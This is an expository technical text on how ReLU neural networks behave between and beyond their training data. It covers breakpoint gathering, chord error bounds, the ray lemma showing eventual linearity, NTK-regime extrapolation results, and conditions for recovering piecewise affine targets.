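The spline bends in all five gaps, including the three where every minimum-norm interpolant is straight. It also goes slightly below the lowest training value and slightly above the highest.

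### The feature-learning regime: breakpoints that gather

In the feature-learning regime, the incoming weights change substantially and the breakpoints move. Three theoretical studies find that the breakpoints gather at a few places, but the studies make different assumptions and disagree on where those places are.

Williams and colleagues show how a training point can attract breakpoints. Only examples on a unit's active side contribute to its gradient, so the velocity of the unit's breakpoint jumps when it passes a training point and that example starts or stops contributing. Breakpoints collect at the point if those just to its left are moving right and those just to its right are moving left. This can happen where the network's error is large and opposite in sign to a weighted average of the errors at neighbouring points. A point that attracts the breakpoints of units with positive outgoing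 weights repels those of units with negative outgoing weights, and vice versa.

This analysis covers one-input networks with one hidden layer and outgoing weights much larger than the incoming ones. It describes a single moment of training, but the errors that drive the breakpoints' motion change as the network learns. In experiments on samples of a sine wave, Williams and colleagues saw breakpoints cluster at the training points as they increased the outgoing weights relative to the incoming ones.

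Maennel and colleagues prove a result about the trained function for networks with one hidden layer and any number of inputs, in the limit of infinitesimally small initial weights and learning rate. While the weights are tiny, the output is close to zero and the error at each example hardly changes. Each unit's incoming weights then drift in a direction that depends only on which examples activate the unit. There are only finitely many such sets of examples, so the units line up along finitely many directions before the loss falls noticeably.

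The final function must therefore be one of a finite list, which depends on the data but not on the width of the network. For K training points with one-dimensional inputs, the function has at most 2K + 1 breakpoints, even if the network has millions of hidden units. In one experiment, the training points came from a W-shaped function with five straight pieces. The breakpoints gathered at its corners, so their number depended on the function's shape, not on the number of examples.

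Infinitesimal initial weights are too strict a model of ordinary training. If all the inputs are within distance 1 of the origin and all the labels are positive, every unit that still contributes to the output points in the same direction. The network then behaves like a single unit and cannot fit most datasets. Weights that start small but not infinitesimal leave some units pointing in other directions, and these can grow later. When Maennel and colleagues rescaled the initial weights in the five-point example, the pieces looked straight for factors up to 0.1 and curved for factors from 0.2 to 0.8.

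Shevchenko, Kungurtsev and Mondelli (2021) prove in *Mean-field Analysis of Piecewise Linear Solutions for Wide ReLU Networks* that gradient descent with a little random noise in each update leads to a function that approaches a piecewise linear one with at most three breakpoints per gap. A gap can have three only if two are at the training points and one is between them. The theorem assumes one input, one hidden layer of unlimited width, squared loss, and a penalty on all weights and biases. It also uses a smoothed and truncated version of ReLU, and the noise goes to zero only after training has converged.

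The limit of three comes from a pair of quadratic inequalities. Consider units that are active to the right of their breakpoint. They can bend the final function at x only if

(Ax − B)² ≥ 1 + x²,

where A and B depend on the errors at the training points to the right of x. Units that are active to the left give a similar inequality. Within one gap, A and B are constant, and the solutions of the two inequalities shrink to at most three points as the noise disappears. The term 1 + x² comes from the penalty on biases, like the factor √(1 + x²) in the cost above.

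A breakpoint in the middle of a gap can greatly change the prediction there. Shevchenko and colleagues give an example with just two training points, (−10, 2) and (10, 2). Their network has no free constant term, so it must build a flat line at height 2 from its biases. For that line, the sum of squares of a unit's three parameters averages at least 4 across units. The average is only 0.8 for the V-shaped function 0.2|x|, because the V needs no biases. In an experiment with 500 hidden units, the network approached the V even without a penalty. It predicted about 0 at x = 0, although both training values were 2. Hanin's penalty would select the flat line, because that penalty does not apply to the term ax + b in his networks.

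It is therefore better supported that breakpoints gather at a few places than that they gather at the training points. In the six-point example, Hanin's penalty allows breakpoints either at the training points or inside the gaps, and a penalty on biases favours breakpoints inside the gaps.

### The error under a curved function

If the true function curves, a network that is straight in a gap must be wrong there. Suppose that the network follows the chord L, the straight line that joins the true values at the two ends of the gap, a and b. For f(x) = x², the difference is

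L(x) − x² = (x − a)(b − x).

It is zero at both ends and largest in the middle, where it equals h²/4 for a gap of width h = b − a.

For any twice-differentiable function f, choose a point x inside the gap and let k be the number for which

f(x) − L(x) = k(x − a)(x − b).

The function f(t) − L(t) − k(t − a)(t − b) is then zero at t = a, t = x and t = b. Its derivative must be zero at least once between each neighbouring pair of these points, so its second derivative is zero somewhere in the gap. The second derivative is f″(t) − 2k, so k = f″(t)/2 for some t in the gap. Since |(x − a)(x − b)| is at most h²/4, the chord error is at most

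h² max|f″| / 8.

The second derivative of x² is 2, so a gap of width 0.1 gives a maximum error of 0.0025, and a gap of width 2 gives a maximum error of 1. Making the gap 20 times as wide makes the maximum error 400 times as large.

A minimum-norm interpolant can do worse than the chord. Take the values of x² at −3, −1, 1 and 3. The discrete curvature is positive at both −1 and 1, so by Hanin's theorem a minimum-norm interpolant can take any value from −3 to 1 at x = 0, where the true value is 0. The chord gives 1. Penalizing biases selects the simplest interpolant, which has one breakpoint, at x = 0, instead of two. It gives −3, the largest error. The cubic spline gives −0.2 and comes closest because the true function is smooth.

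### Better placement with more data

The chord error also depends on whether the network has enough breakpoints to follow the data. Rocha and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of twelve units on evenly spaced samples of x² between −3 and 3. They counted a breakpoint as used if the slope changed by more than 0.05 there.

| Training points | Breakpoints used | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.399 |
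| 10 | 10 | not given |
| 25 | 11 | not given |
| 150 | 12 | 0.052 |

The error fell by a factor of almost eight, while the number of used breakpoints rose by only two, to twelve, the maximum for a network of this size. Rocha and colleagues conclude that the additional data mainly helped the network place its breakpoints better.

With five training points on x² between −3 and 3, the gaps are 1.5 wide and the chord error is 0.56, so the data leave much of the curve undetermined. With 150 points, the gaps are 0.04 wide and the chord error is 0.0004, but a network with twelve breakpoints has at most thirteen straight pieces, so it cannot bend at every training point. Shifting a chord by half its maximum error halves the largest deviation, so the best fit to x² with equal pieces of width h has a maximum error of h²|f″|/16. For thirteen pieces, this is 0.027, and more data cannot reduce it.

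Training does not usually reach this limit. In another experiment, Rocha and colleagues trained networks of eight widths on samples of x², three times each. The maximum errors were between 1.3 and 14.9 times the lowest possible for the number of pieces the network used. In 23 of the 24 runs, they were higher than the error of the chords for that number of pieces. A network with ten hidden units had errors of up to 0.270 between −1 and 4, while the best function with eleven pieces would have stayed within 0.026. The number of available breakpoints therefore only partly explains the errors in the gaps.

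### Many inputs and many layers

With more than one input variable, training points no longer have a natural order, and there can be more than one way to interpolate linearly between them. For example, a square with a training point at each corner can be split into two triangles along either diagonal. If the values at the corners do not lie on one plane, the two splits give different functions.

Some of the results also hold for networks with many inputs and one hidden layer. Maennel and colleagues' theorem covers this case, although the number of possible directions can grow like K^d for K examples and d inputs. When they trained a network on the four corners of a square, with target values 0, 1, 2 and 3, it learned a function that needs only two hidden units. *Global Minimizers of ℓ^p-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks* also has sparsity results for many inputs.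 Shevchenko and colleagues cite a proof that training with several inputs in the kernel regime minimises a related measure of roughness.

Hanin's gap-by-gap description is harder to extend to networks with more than one input. Earlier work translates the penalty on weights into a penalty on the function for any number of inputs, but this does not directly give the function's shape between training points. *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity* describes finding that shape as very challenging. Williams and colleagues note that the number of cases in their analysis would grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

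The number of straight pieces needed to fill the gaps also grows with the number of inputs. To keep the error below ε for a general curved function of d inputs, a network needs on the order of ε^(−d/2) pieces, according to results that Rocha and colleagues cite. For an error of 0.01, this is about 10 pieces with one input and 10¹⁰ with ten inputs, ignoring constant factors. The estimate does not apply to functions with a simpler structure, such as those that depend on only a few of their inputs.

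The evidence for real, high-dimensional data is indirect. Maennel and colleagues simulated their idealised training on MNIST by adding hidden units one at a time. With many training examples, the resulting networks were about as accurate as those trained in the usual way and used few units compared with the number of examples. With fewer examples, ordinary training was clearly better, so the idealised model leaves out something that matters for generalisation.

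Maennel and colleagues saw the same zigzag through the five points in deep networks, but analysed only networks with one hidden layer. Williams and colleagues treat hidden units as interchangeable particles, an approach that does not extend easily to several layers. Patel and Montúfar describe the movement of linear regions during training as a major open problem even for shallow networks. The one-dimensional theorems therefore do not explain why region boundaries in deep classifiers collect between the classes, though they show that the same data can lead to very different functions in a gap.

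## Why the network is exactly linear far enough from the data

Far enough out along any ray from the origin, a ReLU network computes a single affine function. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove this as a lemma for their result about overconfident classifiers. The proof uses only the facts that there are finitely many linear regions and that each is convex. It doesn't depend on the training data, so the lemma also holds for a network with random weights.

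### Every ray ends in one region

For any nonzero direction v, the inputs tv trace a ray from the origin as t grows from zero. Each region is convex, so it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, and the ray cannot leave a region and later return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, say R, the ray changes region at most R − 1 times. After the last change, it stays in the same region for all larger t. The proof in the supplement to the paper follows the same reasoning.

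The lemma requires that there are finitely many regions and that each one is convex. A triangle wave that goes on forever has infinitely many pieces, so it never becomes straight for good. Two interlocking spirals divide the plane into only two regions, but these are not convex, and a ray from the centre crosses between them endlessly.

Hanin and Rolnick point out that a linear region combining several activation patterns need not be convex. In that case, the argument applies to the set of inputs for each pattern, and the affine map stops changing once the pattern is fixed.

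The same argument works for a half-line that starts at any point, or along which only some of the inputs change. *Know Your Limits* (2020) uses a version where one input variable grows while the others stay fixed. Hein and colleagues' lemma also covers convolutional layers, skip connections, max pooling and leaky ReLU (which has a small slope for negative inputs instead of being flat), since they all give finitely many affine pieces.

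### The slope depends only on the weights

Setting every bias to zero gives the bias-free network f₀. For positive t, ReLU(ta) = t ReLU(a), so multiplying the input by t multiplies the output of every layer by t. So f₀(tv) = t f₀(v) for any depth and width, as *A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations* (2019) explains.

In the original network, taking the factor t outside ReLU divides the bias by t. For a unit with weights w and bias b,

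ReLU(t w·v + b) = t ReLU(w·v + b/t).

Repeating this in every layer shows that f(tv) is t times what the same network would output at v if every bias were divided by t. As t grows, the biases therefore matter less relative to the size of the output.

The difference between f and f₀ does not generally vanish, but it stays below a fixed limit. Hertrich, Basu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Lower Bounds on the Depth of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove this one layer at a time. Let W_ℓ and b_ℓ be the weights and biases of layer ℓ, and let E_ℓ be a bound on the distance between the two networks' pre-activations in that layer. In the first layer, the pre-activations differ by exactly b₁. ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, and the next layer stretches it by at most ‖W_ℓ‖, the largest factor by which W_ℓ can lengthen a vector. So

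E₁ = ‖b₁‖ and E_ℓ = ‖W_ℓ‖ E_{ℓ−1} + ‖b_ℓ‖.

None of these numbers depends on the input.

By the ray lemma, f(tv) = pt + c for all large t, with some slope p and constant c. The difference between f(tv) and f₀(tv) is then (p − f₀(v))t + c. It can stay bounded only if p = f₀(v), which gives

f(tv) = t f₀(v) + c(v) for all large enough t.

The constant c(v) depends on the direction v. In a network with one hidden layer, it is the output bias plus the sum, over the hidden units that are active far enough along the ray, of each unit's outgoing weight times its bias.

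Biases therefore do not affect the slope far from the data, although they are essential for fitting most data. *A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations* proves that, on a bounded set of inputs, bias-free networks cannot closely approximate any continuous function that lacks the scaling property of f₀.

The slope far from the data also cannot exceed the network's steepest slope, as Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) observe in *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*. For any inputs x and y, f₀(x) − f₀(y) is the limit of (f(tx) − f(ty))/t as t grows. Therefore, if f changes by at most K per unit of distance, so does f₀.

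### Checking the formula on small networks

The three-breakpoint example has weights 1, −2 and 1 and biases 0, −1 and −2. Without the biases it becomes

ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x) + ReLU(x) = 0,

so the far slope is zero in both directions. To the right, all three units are on and the constant is 1·0 + (−2)(−1) + 1·(−2) = 0. Changing the last weight to 1.5 gives f₀(x) = 0.5 ReLU(x) and a constant of 2 − 3 = −1, which agrees with the line 0.5x − 1 found earlier.

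The constant can differ between directions even if the slope is zero in both. The two-breakpoint fit to the six training points, 3 ReLU(x − 5/3) − 3 ReLU(x − 10/3), is also zero everywhere without its biases. With them, its constant is 0 to the left of both breakpoints and −5 + 10 = 5 to the right.

With two inputs there are infinitely many directions. Consider the network

g(x, y) = ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(y − 3),

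whose bias-free version is g₀(x, y) = ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(y).

| Direction v | Slope g₀(v) | g(tv) for large t | Last breakpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | t − 1 | t = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 2t − 6 | t = 3 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 3t − 7 | t = 3 |
| (1, 0.01) | 1.02 | 1.02t − 7 | t = 300 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | none |

The starting point of a half-line affects the constant but not the slope. Along the half-line straight up from the origin, the output is eventually 2t − 6. Along the one straight up from (5, 0), it is eventually 2t − 2, because the first unit is on and adds 4. *Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?* (Ebrahim, Hussein and El-Kotory, 2026) states the general result that the slope is the same from every starting point.

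### The far field is a set of cones

The lines x = 1 and y = 3 divide the plane into four regions that meet at the point (1, 3), and g equals a different affine map on each: 0, x − 1, 2y − 6 and x + 2y − 7. Each region is a cone, meaning here that it contains every half-line that starts at its corner and passes through another of its points.

In a bias-free network, every region is a cone with its tip at the origin, because an input and its positive multiples have the same activation pattern. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) describes such regions for a single layer and notes that adding biases allows a region to have several corners, anywhere in the input space.

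Dividing every bias by t zooms out on the original regions. As t grows, bounded regions shrink towards the origin. A strip between two parallel boundaries has constant width, so it shrinks to a line. Regions that widen with distance come to look like cones from the origin, and together these cones cover almost every direction. The far field therefore consists of finitely many cones, each with one affine map, and two cones can have the same map. In the three-breakpoint example, the cones are the left and right half-lines, and the map is zero on both.

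For one hidden layer, a classical formula gives the number of unbounded regions. If the n boundaries are in general position in d dimensions, C(n − 1, d) of the regions are bounded and the rest are unbounded. With 64 units and two inputs, only 128 of the 2,081 regions are unbounded. With 16 units and four inputs, as in some of the networks Gaines and Bi trained, 1,152 of the 2,517 are unbounded. With 1,000 units and the 784 inputs of an MNIST image, fewer than one region in 10⁷⁰ is bounded. Nearly every region of such a network extends to infinity in some direction, so the network does not consist of a core of bounded regions around the data with a few unbounded ones outside.

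#### Boundaries between cones never end

A function can be linear along every ray without being one linear function. If g were a single affine function outside some large circle, its slopes in opposite directions would be negatives of each other. But its slope is 3 in direction (1, 1) and 0 in direction (−1, −1). So g has at least two different affine pieces however far from the origin we look, with a boundary between them.

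In this example the lines x = 1 and y = 3 continue forever, and any circle around the origin with a radius greater than 4 crosses them four times. If we move straight outwards, we eventually stop crossing boundaries, but if we move around the circle, we cross them however large it is. Later layers can also produce boundaries of finite extent, like the closed ring in Gaines and Bi's drawing, and a large enough circle lies entirely outside these.

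DeepGOF-1, a trained network examined by Ebrahim and colleagues, is far from linear over the far field as a whole. It is a convolutional network with 18,273 parameters that tests whether a statistical model fits its data. Its input is a 6 × 6 map of the model's errors, and a high score is evidence of a bad fit. As the sample grows, a real misfit pushes the map further out in a fixed direction, so the test will eventually detect the misfit if the far slope in that direction is positive. Ebrahim and colleagues calculated the slope in each direction by running the network once with its biases removed. It was positive in all 250,000 random directions they tried, whereas a nonzero linear function would have had a negative slope in about half of them. A targeted search, however, found a direction with a slope of −0.28, in which the map is a checkerboard of positive and negative errors.

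Depth affects which sets of cones are possible. For example, a network with two hidden layers can have an output that grows towards +∞ in the octants of three-dimensional space where the product of the coordinates is positive, and towards −∞ in the octants where it is negative, but a network with one hidden layer cannot. With one hidden layer, f₀(v) − f₀(−v) is always a linear function of v, because ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a. This linear function would have to be positive at (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). These vectors add up to zero, so the function's values at them must also add up to zero, which is impossible if all four are positive. *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* (Liu and Yang, 2026) proves the stronger result that even on points whose coordinates are all at least 1 in absolute value, a network with one hidden layer cannot give the two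 kinds of octant outputs of opposite sign.

### Does the network extend the last fitted piece?

Rocha and colleagues give a common explanation of linear extrapolation. They say that there are no examples outside the range of the data to create further boundaries, so the outermost regions extend indefinitely and the network continues the affine map it had at the edge of the data.

One-dimensional networks often continue in a straight line from the edge of the training data. A bend beyond the last example does not lower the training loss, and a minimum-norm interpolant extends the line through the two outermost points on each side. If a network fits x² closely between −3 and 3 and has no breakpoints outside that interval, its slope to the right of 3 is about 6.

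A ReLU network is linear far from the data because a finite number of units can produce only a finite number of bends, and therefore a finite number of linear regions. An untrained network is also linear far out, and training on more distant examples would not prevent this. Missing data can explain why training did not correct the particular line the network follows, but not why the network is linear there.

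#### Breakpoints beyond the data

The last linear piece fitted to the data may also end soon after the data do. Suppose a network with one hidden layer contains the term 2 ReLU(x − 50), and all the training inputs are below 10. The unit is off at every example, and a small change to its weights or bias leaves it off, so its gradient is zero and gradient descent without weight decay never changes it. The network's slope still increases by 2 at x = 50, although this term has no effect on the training loss.

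Such units can be present from the start. If the initial weights and biases are Gaussian with variance 1, about 20% of the breakpoints lie outside the interval from −3 to 3, or about 13 in a layer of 64 units. About half of these units, six or seven, are off throughout the interval, so training on data from that interval doesn't change them. The others are on throughout the interval and contribute an affine function to the fit, so training does adjust them. They still switch off somewhere outside the interval unless training moves their breakpoints into it. Smaller initial biases put fewer breakpoints outside the interval.

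#### Regions without any data

With several inputs, a ray can end in a region whose affine map was never fitted to any example. Suppose the network g has training data in three of its four regions, but none where x > 1 and y > 3. In direction (1, 1), g has slopes 0, 1 and 2 in the three regions with data. In the empty region its slope is 3, because two units that were fitted to different examples are both on there and their contributions add. In general, f₀(v) can combine weights that training adjusted for examples in many different places.

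The explanation may fit classifiers better than regression networks, because Gaines and Bi found that regions with training examples were unbounded more often than average in classifiers and less often than average in regression networks. Even an unbounded region extends forever only in certain directions, and a path from an example in any other direction will cross into a different region.

### Finding the unbounded regions

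We can find the final affine function along a given ray with one modified forward pass. When t is large, every pre-activation along the ray has the form pt + q, so we only need to track the pair (p, q) for each unit. A unit is on for large t if p is positive, or if p is zero and q is positive. It then passes its pair to the next layer; otherwise it passes (0, 0). The pair at the output is the slope f₀(v) and the constant c(v). For g in direction (1, 0), the hidden pairs are (1, −1) and (0, −3), so only the first unit is on and the output is t − 1, as in the table.

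Ponomarchuk, Koutschan and Moser (2022), in *Unboundedness of Linear Regions of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, give a test for the region around a chosen input. They write the region as the set of inputs x with Wx ≤ b, with one row for each hidden unit. Each nonzero row of W is a vector that points out of the region, at right angles to one of the hyperplanes that limit it. The region is bounded exactly when two conditions hold:

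- No nonzero vector u satisfies Wu = 0. If there were one, a straight line in direction u could run through the region without ever reaching a boundary.
- Some combination of the rows, with every coefficient at least 1, adds up to zero. This means that the outward vectors balance, so the boundaries leave no way out.

The region x ≤ 1, y ≤ 3 of the network g has outward vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). No positive combination of them is zero, so the region is unbounded. Adding the condition x + y ≥ 0 gives a third outward vector, (−1, −1). The three vectors sum to zero, and the region is now a triangle.

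The first condition can be checked with linear algebra, and the second with a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. If the network has fewer hidden units than inputs, the first condition always fails, so every region is unbounded and no linear program is needed. Ponomarchuk and colleagues found that numerical accuracy matters in practice. One standard solver failed on some of their problems, while another succeeded.

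To find all the unbounded regions, we first have to list every region. Gaines and Bi start from one region and solve a linear program for each hidden unit to check whether its boundary forms a face of that region. They then cross each face and repeat the procedure. In their trained networks, regions with more neighbours were more likely to be unbounded. The exceptions were regions with exactly as many neighbours as there are inputs, which are always unbounded because a bounded region in d dimensions needs at least d + 1 faces. *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions* (2022) instead works out the structure from the corners. Gaines and Bi cite a result that every region has a corner if the first layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. In that case, the unbounded regions can also be found from their corners.

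All these lists become impractically long for large networks. Some programs therefore search only a bounded part of the input space, an option that *ReLU Neural Networks, Polyhedral Decompositions, and Persistent Homology* (2023) also describes, but this cuts off the unbounded regions.

### The lemma gives no distance

The ray lemma guarantees that every ray has a last breakpoint but does not bound its distance. In the network g, the last breakpoint in direction (1, ε) is at t = 3/ε for small positive ε. A ray that is almost parallel to a boundary may cross it only very far out, so no single radius is large enough for all directions.

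The slope formula also doesn't give the distance at which the network becomes linear. Multiplying every hidden-layer bias by 1,000 moves every region boundary 1,000 times as far from the origin but leaves f₀ unchanged. Two networks can therefore have the same slope in every direction far away, even if one is already linear along a ray just beyond the data and the other still changes slope at a thousand times that distance.

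## How soon predictions become linear and when the line is correct

The ray lemma shows that a finite ReLU network eventually becomes linear along every ray from the origin, but not how soon. Xu and colleagues prove that, for very wide networks with one hidden layer trained by gradient descent, the slope at distance t along a ray differs from its final value by at most a constant divided by t. They also give conditions under which such a network correctly extrapolates a linear target.

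### The kernel of a very wide network

The proofs apply to the NTK regime, in which the network has unlimited width, suitably scaled random initial weights and infinitesimally small gradient steps. If such a network trains to convergence with squared loss, its prediction, averaged over the initial weights, is

f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + … + α_N K(x, x_N),

where the numbers α_i make f fit every training value. The kernel K(x, x′) is the dot product of two gradients, those of the output at x and at x′ with respect to the weights, averaged over the random initial weights. It is large when a change in the weights that raises the output at x also raises it at x′.

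For one hidden layer without biases, and up to a constant factor, the kernel is

K(x, x′) = x·x′ P(w·x > 0 and w·x′ > 0) + E[ReLU(w·x) ReLU(w·x′)],

where w is a Gaussian weight vector. The first term comes from training the incoming weights and the second from training the outgoing ones. Both depend only on the lengths of x and x′ and the angle θ between them, and they add up to

K(x, x′) = ‖x‖ ‖x′‖ (2(π − θ) cos θ + sin θ) / 2π.

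Two inputs in the same direction have K = ‖x‖ ‖x′‖, and two in opposite directions have K = 0. A bias acts like a weight on an extra input coordinate that always equals 1, so replacing x with x̂ = (x, 1) in the same formula gives the kernel for a network with biases.

### How fast the slope settles

Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues states that for every direction v there is a final slope β_v such that

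|(f(tv + hv) − f(tv))/h − β_v| ≤ C/t

for every step h > 0 and all large t. Both β_v and C depend on the direction and the training data.

The proof writes the network as a weighted sum of features. Every possible weight vector w contributes the features x̂ and w·x̂, which both become zero when w·x̂ is negative. Training fixes the weights on these features. A step from tv to (t + h)v then changes the output in two ways:

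- Units that are on at tv contribute a steady slope. These are the units with w·(v, 1/t) ≥ 0. As t grows, the vector (v, 1/t) turns towards (v, 0), and the angle between them is arctan(1/t) if v has length 1. The set of active units therefore differs from its limit by a fraction arctan(1/t)/π of all units, which is less than 1/(πt).
- Some units switch during the step. Their share is of order h/(t(t + h)), and each changes the output by an amount that is at most proportional to t + h. Dividing by h to get a slope leaves a contribution of order 1/t.

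The true rate is faster for any finite training set. Multiplying x̂ by a positive number multiplies the kernel by the same number, so along a ray each kernel term has the form t k(1/t), where k is smooth near zero. With u = 1/t, the term's slope is k(u) − u k′(u), in which the parts proportional to u cancel. The slope error therefore falls at least as fast as 1/t².

Neither rate gives a distance that holds for every dataset, because the constants depend on the data.

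### Why counting regions is not enough

An infinitely wide network has no last breakpoint. With Gaussian weights and biases of equal variance, a fraction arctan(1/t)/π of the hidden units switch on or off beyond distance t along a given ray. This is 3.2% of the units for t = 10 and 0.32% for t = 100, so in a layer of a million units, more than 3,000 switch beyond t = 100. Training in the NTK regime hardly moves these breakpoints.

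The ray lemma therefore becomes less informative as the network gets wider. It guarantees a final affine piece at any finite width, but that piece starts farther and farther out. Theorem 1 instead adds up the effects of all breakpoints beyond a given distance. Each unit has less influence on the slope in a wider network, so even an unlimited number of distant breakpoints can have a small combined effect. The limiting function bends slightly at every distance and only approaches a straight line.

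### Tests on finite networks

Xu and colleagues tested whether the predictions of ordinary networks also become linear soon after inputs move outside the training data. They trained networks with two or four layers and widths of 64, 128 or 512, using inputs of one, two or eight dimensions. The training inputs filled a cube or lay on a sphere around the origin. They tested more than 2,000 combinations of targets, data distributions and training settings.

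For each trained network, they chose 5,000 random directions. Starting at the edge of the training support, they recorded about 100 predictions in each direction, in steps of a tenth of the data's range r, and fitted a straight line to them. They measured the fit by R², which is 1 for a perfect line. In the main text they report that R² was always above 0.99, but in the appendix they say, more carefully, that it was above 0.99 in over 96% of the results.

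R² is a lenient measure of straightness here. On the interval from r to 11r, a straight line fits t² with an R² of 0.956 and √t with an R² of 0.982. Most of the networks were closer to straight than either of these curves, but a function with an R² of 0.99 can still bend to some extent.

Four of the targets were nonlinear:

| Target | Behaviour along a ray | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, xᵀAx | grows like t² | failed |
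| Sum of cos(2πx_i) | oscillates | failed |
| Sum of √x_i | grows like √t | failed |
| L1 norm, the sum of \|x_i\| | linear | succeeded with suitable settings |

The networks had 20,000 training examples, and the test inputs extended up to 20 times as far as the training data. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) reports the same failure for polynomials of degree above one. Linear targets were the easiest, and networks extrapolated them well over a wide range of settings, provided the training data covered enough directions.

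### When the network recovers a linear target

Suppose the target is g(x) = β·x in d dimensions. Xu and colleagues show in Lemma 1 that 2d training examples are enough for a network in the NTK regime to learn g exactly everywhere, provided the inputs are d vectors at right angles to one another and their negatives.

In two dimensions, the four inputs can be e₁ = (1, 0), e₂ = (0, 1), −e₁ and −e₂. If x makes an angle θ with e₁, it makes an angle π − θ with −e₁. Substituting both angles into the kernel formula gives

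K(x, e₁) − K(x, −e₁) = ‖x‖ cos θ = x₁,

and the same calculation for e₂ gives x₂. For the target β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, the function

f(x) = β₁[K(x, e₁) − K(x, −e₁)] + β₂[K(x, e₂) − K(x, −e₂)]

is a weighted sum of kernel values at the training inputs and fits all four examples. Only one such function exists, so it is what the network learns, and it equals the target for every x.

Ordinary linear regression needs only two examples here. The ReLU network needs four because it can have different slopes in opposite directions.

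Xu and colleagues checked the lemma by computing the kernel solution for 100 randomly rotated training sets of this kind. The test error was zero to within the computer's numerical precision.

#### Covering every direction

Theorem 2 replaces the special examples with a condition on the training distribution. The distribution's support must contain a connected set that meets every ray from the origin, such as a cube around the origin. Under this condition, the network's prediction at any input converges in probability to the linear target as the number of random examples grows.

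The condition concerns directions, not distances, because the proof, like that of Lemma 1, uses the kernel without biases. A bias-free network satisfies f(tv) = t f(v) for positive t, so its value at one point determines its values along the whole ray from the origin through that point. Data that determine f in every direction therefore determine it everywhere.

#### Missing directions

With only e₁ and e₂ as training inputs and the target x₁ + x₂, both training values are 1. The two examples also have the same coefficient α, and fitting them requires

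α[K(e₁, e₁) + K(e₁, e₂)] = α(1 + 1/2π) = 1,

so α ≈ 0.863. At −e₁ the prediction is α/2π ≈ 0.14, although the target is −1. The table compares this network with two others in the NTK regime. One has unlimited data throughout the positive quadrant, and the other has the four examples of Lemma 1.

| Input | Target | Only e₁ and e₂ | Whole positive quadrant | All four points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1.57 | 2 | 2 |
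| (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.14 | −0.05 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | −2 | −0.16 | −0.10 | −2 |

Unlimited training data in the positive quadrant correct the network's predictions there but hardly improve them in the opposite quadrant. Adding two examples in directions the data don't cover improves those predictions more than adding any number of examples in the positive quadrant.

Xu and colleagues found the same in experiments with ordinary networks, which they trained on 10,000 examples of linear targets with up to 32 inputs. Errors outside the training range were small when the data covered all directions. They were much larger when some coordinates were always positive or always negative, or when the first coordinate was fixed at 0.1, which leaves out every direction in which that coordinate is zero or negative.

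Xu and colleagues suggest that directions missing from the training data help explain why spurious correlations harm extrapolation. For example, if the camels in an image collection appear only in deserts, the collection lacks some combinations of features and does not cover the corresponding directions.

### What biases change

Theorem 1 allows for biases, but the proofs of Lemma 1 and Theorem 2 do not, and this affects whether the line is correct. Take one input, the target g(x) = x, and training examples at x = −1 and x = 1. Without biases, the two examples satisfy Lemma 1 and the network learns f(x) = x. With biases, the kernel formula gives, for x > 1,

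f(x) = α [x + (2x/π) arctan(1/x) + 1/2 − 1/π], with α = 1/(2 − 1/π) ≈ 0.595.

The slope is 0.70 just beyond x = 1, 0.62 at x = 2, 0.60 at x = 3 and finally 0.595. The prediction is therefore almost a straight line a short distance beyond the data, but at x = 10 it equals 6.4 instead of 10.

More examples in the same interval barely help. Even with unlimited data between −1 and 1, the final slope is only 0.60. A wider interval helps much more. Unlimited data between −10 and 10 give a final slope of 0.96, because the data extend well beyond most of the initial breakpoints and leave the function little freedom outside that interval.

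When the network has biases, covering every direction is therefore not sufficient for exact recovery in the NTK regime. The range of the data relative to the size of the biases also matters. This is consistent with the successful experiments, in which the cubes of training data for linear targets extended to 5 or 10 in each coordinate.

### Representability and observability

Rocha and colleagues propose two conditions for correct extrapolation that are not limited to linear targets:

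- Representability: the network can express the target exactly. For a ReLU network, the target must be a piecewise affine function with finitely many pieces.
- Observability: the training data determine which of these functions is the target. Rocha and colleagues take this to mean that every vertex, or corner, of the target lies inside the training region, so that the data include part of each outermost piece.

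The function |x| can satisfy both conditions. It equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and its only vertex is at zero. According to Rocha and colleagues, a ReLU network trained on an interval around zero recovers the function and extrapolates with essentially no error.

Hanin's theorem on minimum-norm interpolants supports this even when no example lies at the vertex. If the training data are values of |x| at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, a minimum-norm interpolant must continue the line through the two outermost points on each side. The data therefore determine that it equals |x| everywhere outside the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, but at x = 0 it can take any value from 0 to 0.5.

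#### A sawtooth seen only in part

Rocha and colleagues also consider a sawtooth with fifty teeth, where the training data cover only three. They argue that the network can represent all fifty but will not produce the other 47, because the data contain no information about where the remaining vertices are. They report no experiment on this example.

Suppose each tooth is a tent of height 1 and width 2, so that the sawtooth runs from x = 0 to x = 100, and the training data cover the interval from 0 to 6. The third tooth falls to zero at x = 6 with slope −1, and a minimum-norm interpolant continues this line. It gives −1 at x = 7, where the sawtooth is 1, and −94 at x = 100, where the sawtooth is 0.

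Data covering all fifty teeth would satisfy the observability condition. A sawtooth that repeats forever has infinitely many pieces, so no finite ReLU network can represent it, and no bounded training region can contain all its vertices.

#### Are the two conditions sufficient?

Networks extrapolate correctly when the target is piecewise affine and the training data cover its pieces. Rocha and colleagues use these successes as a control for their explanation of the failures, because they would expect networks to fail on all kinds of targets if the cause were too little data, poor optimisation or insufficient scale.

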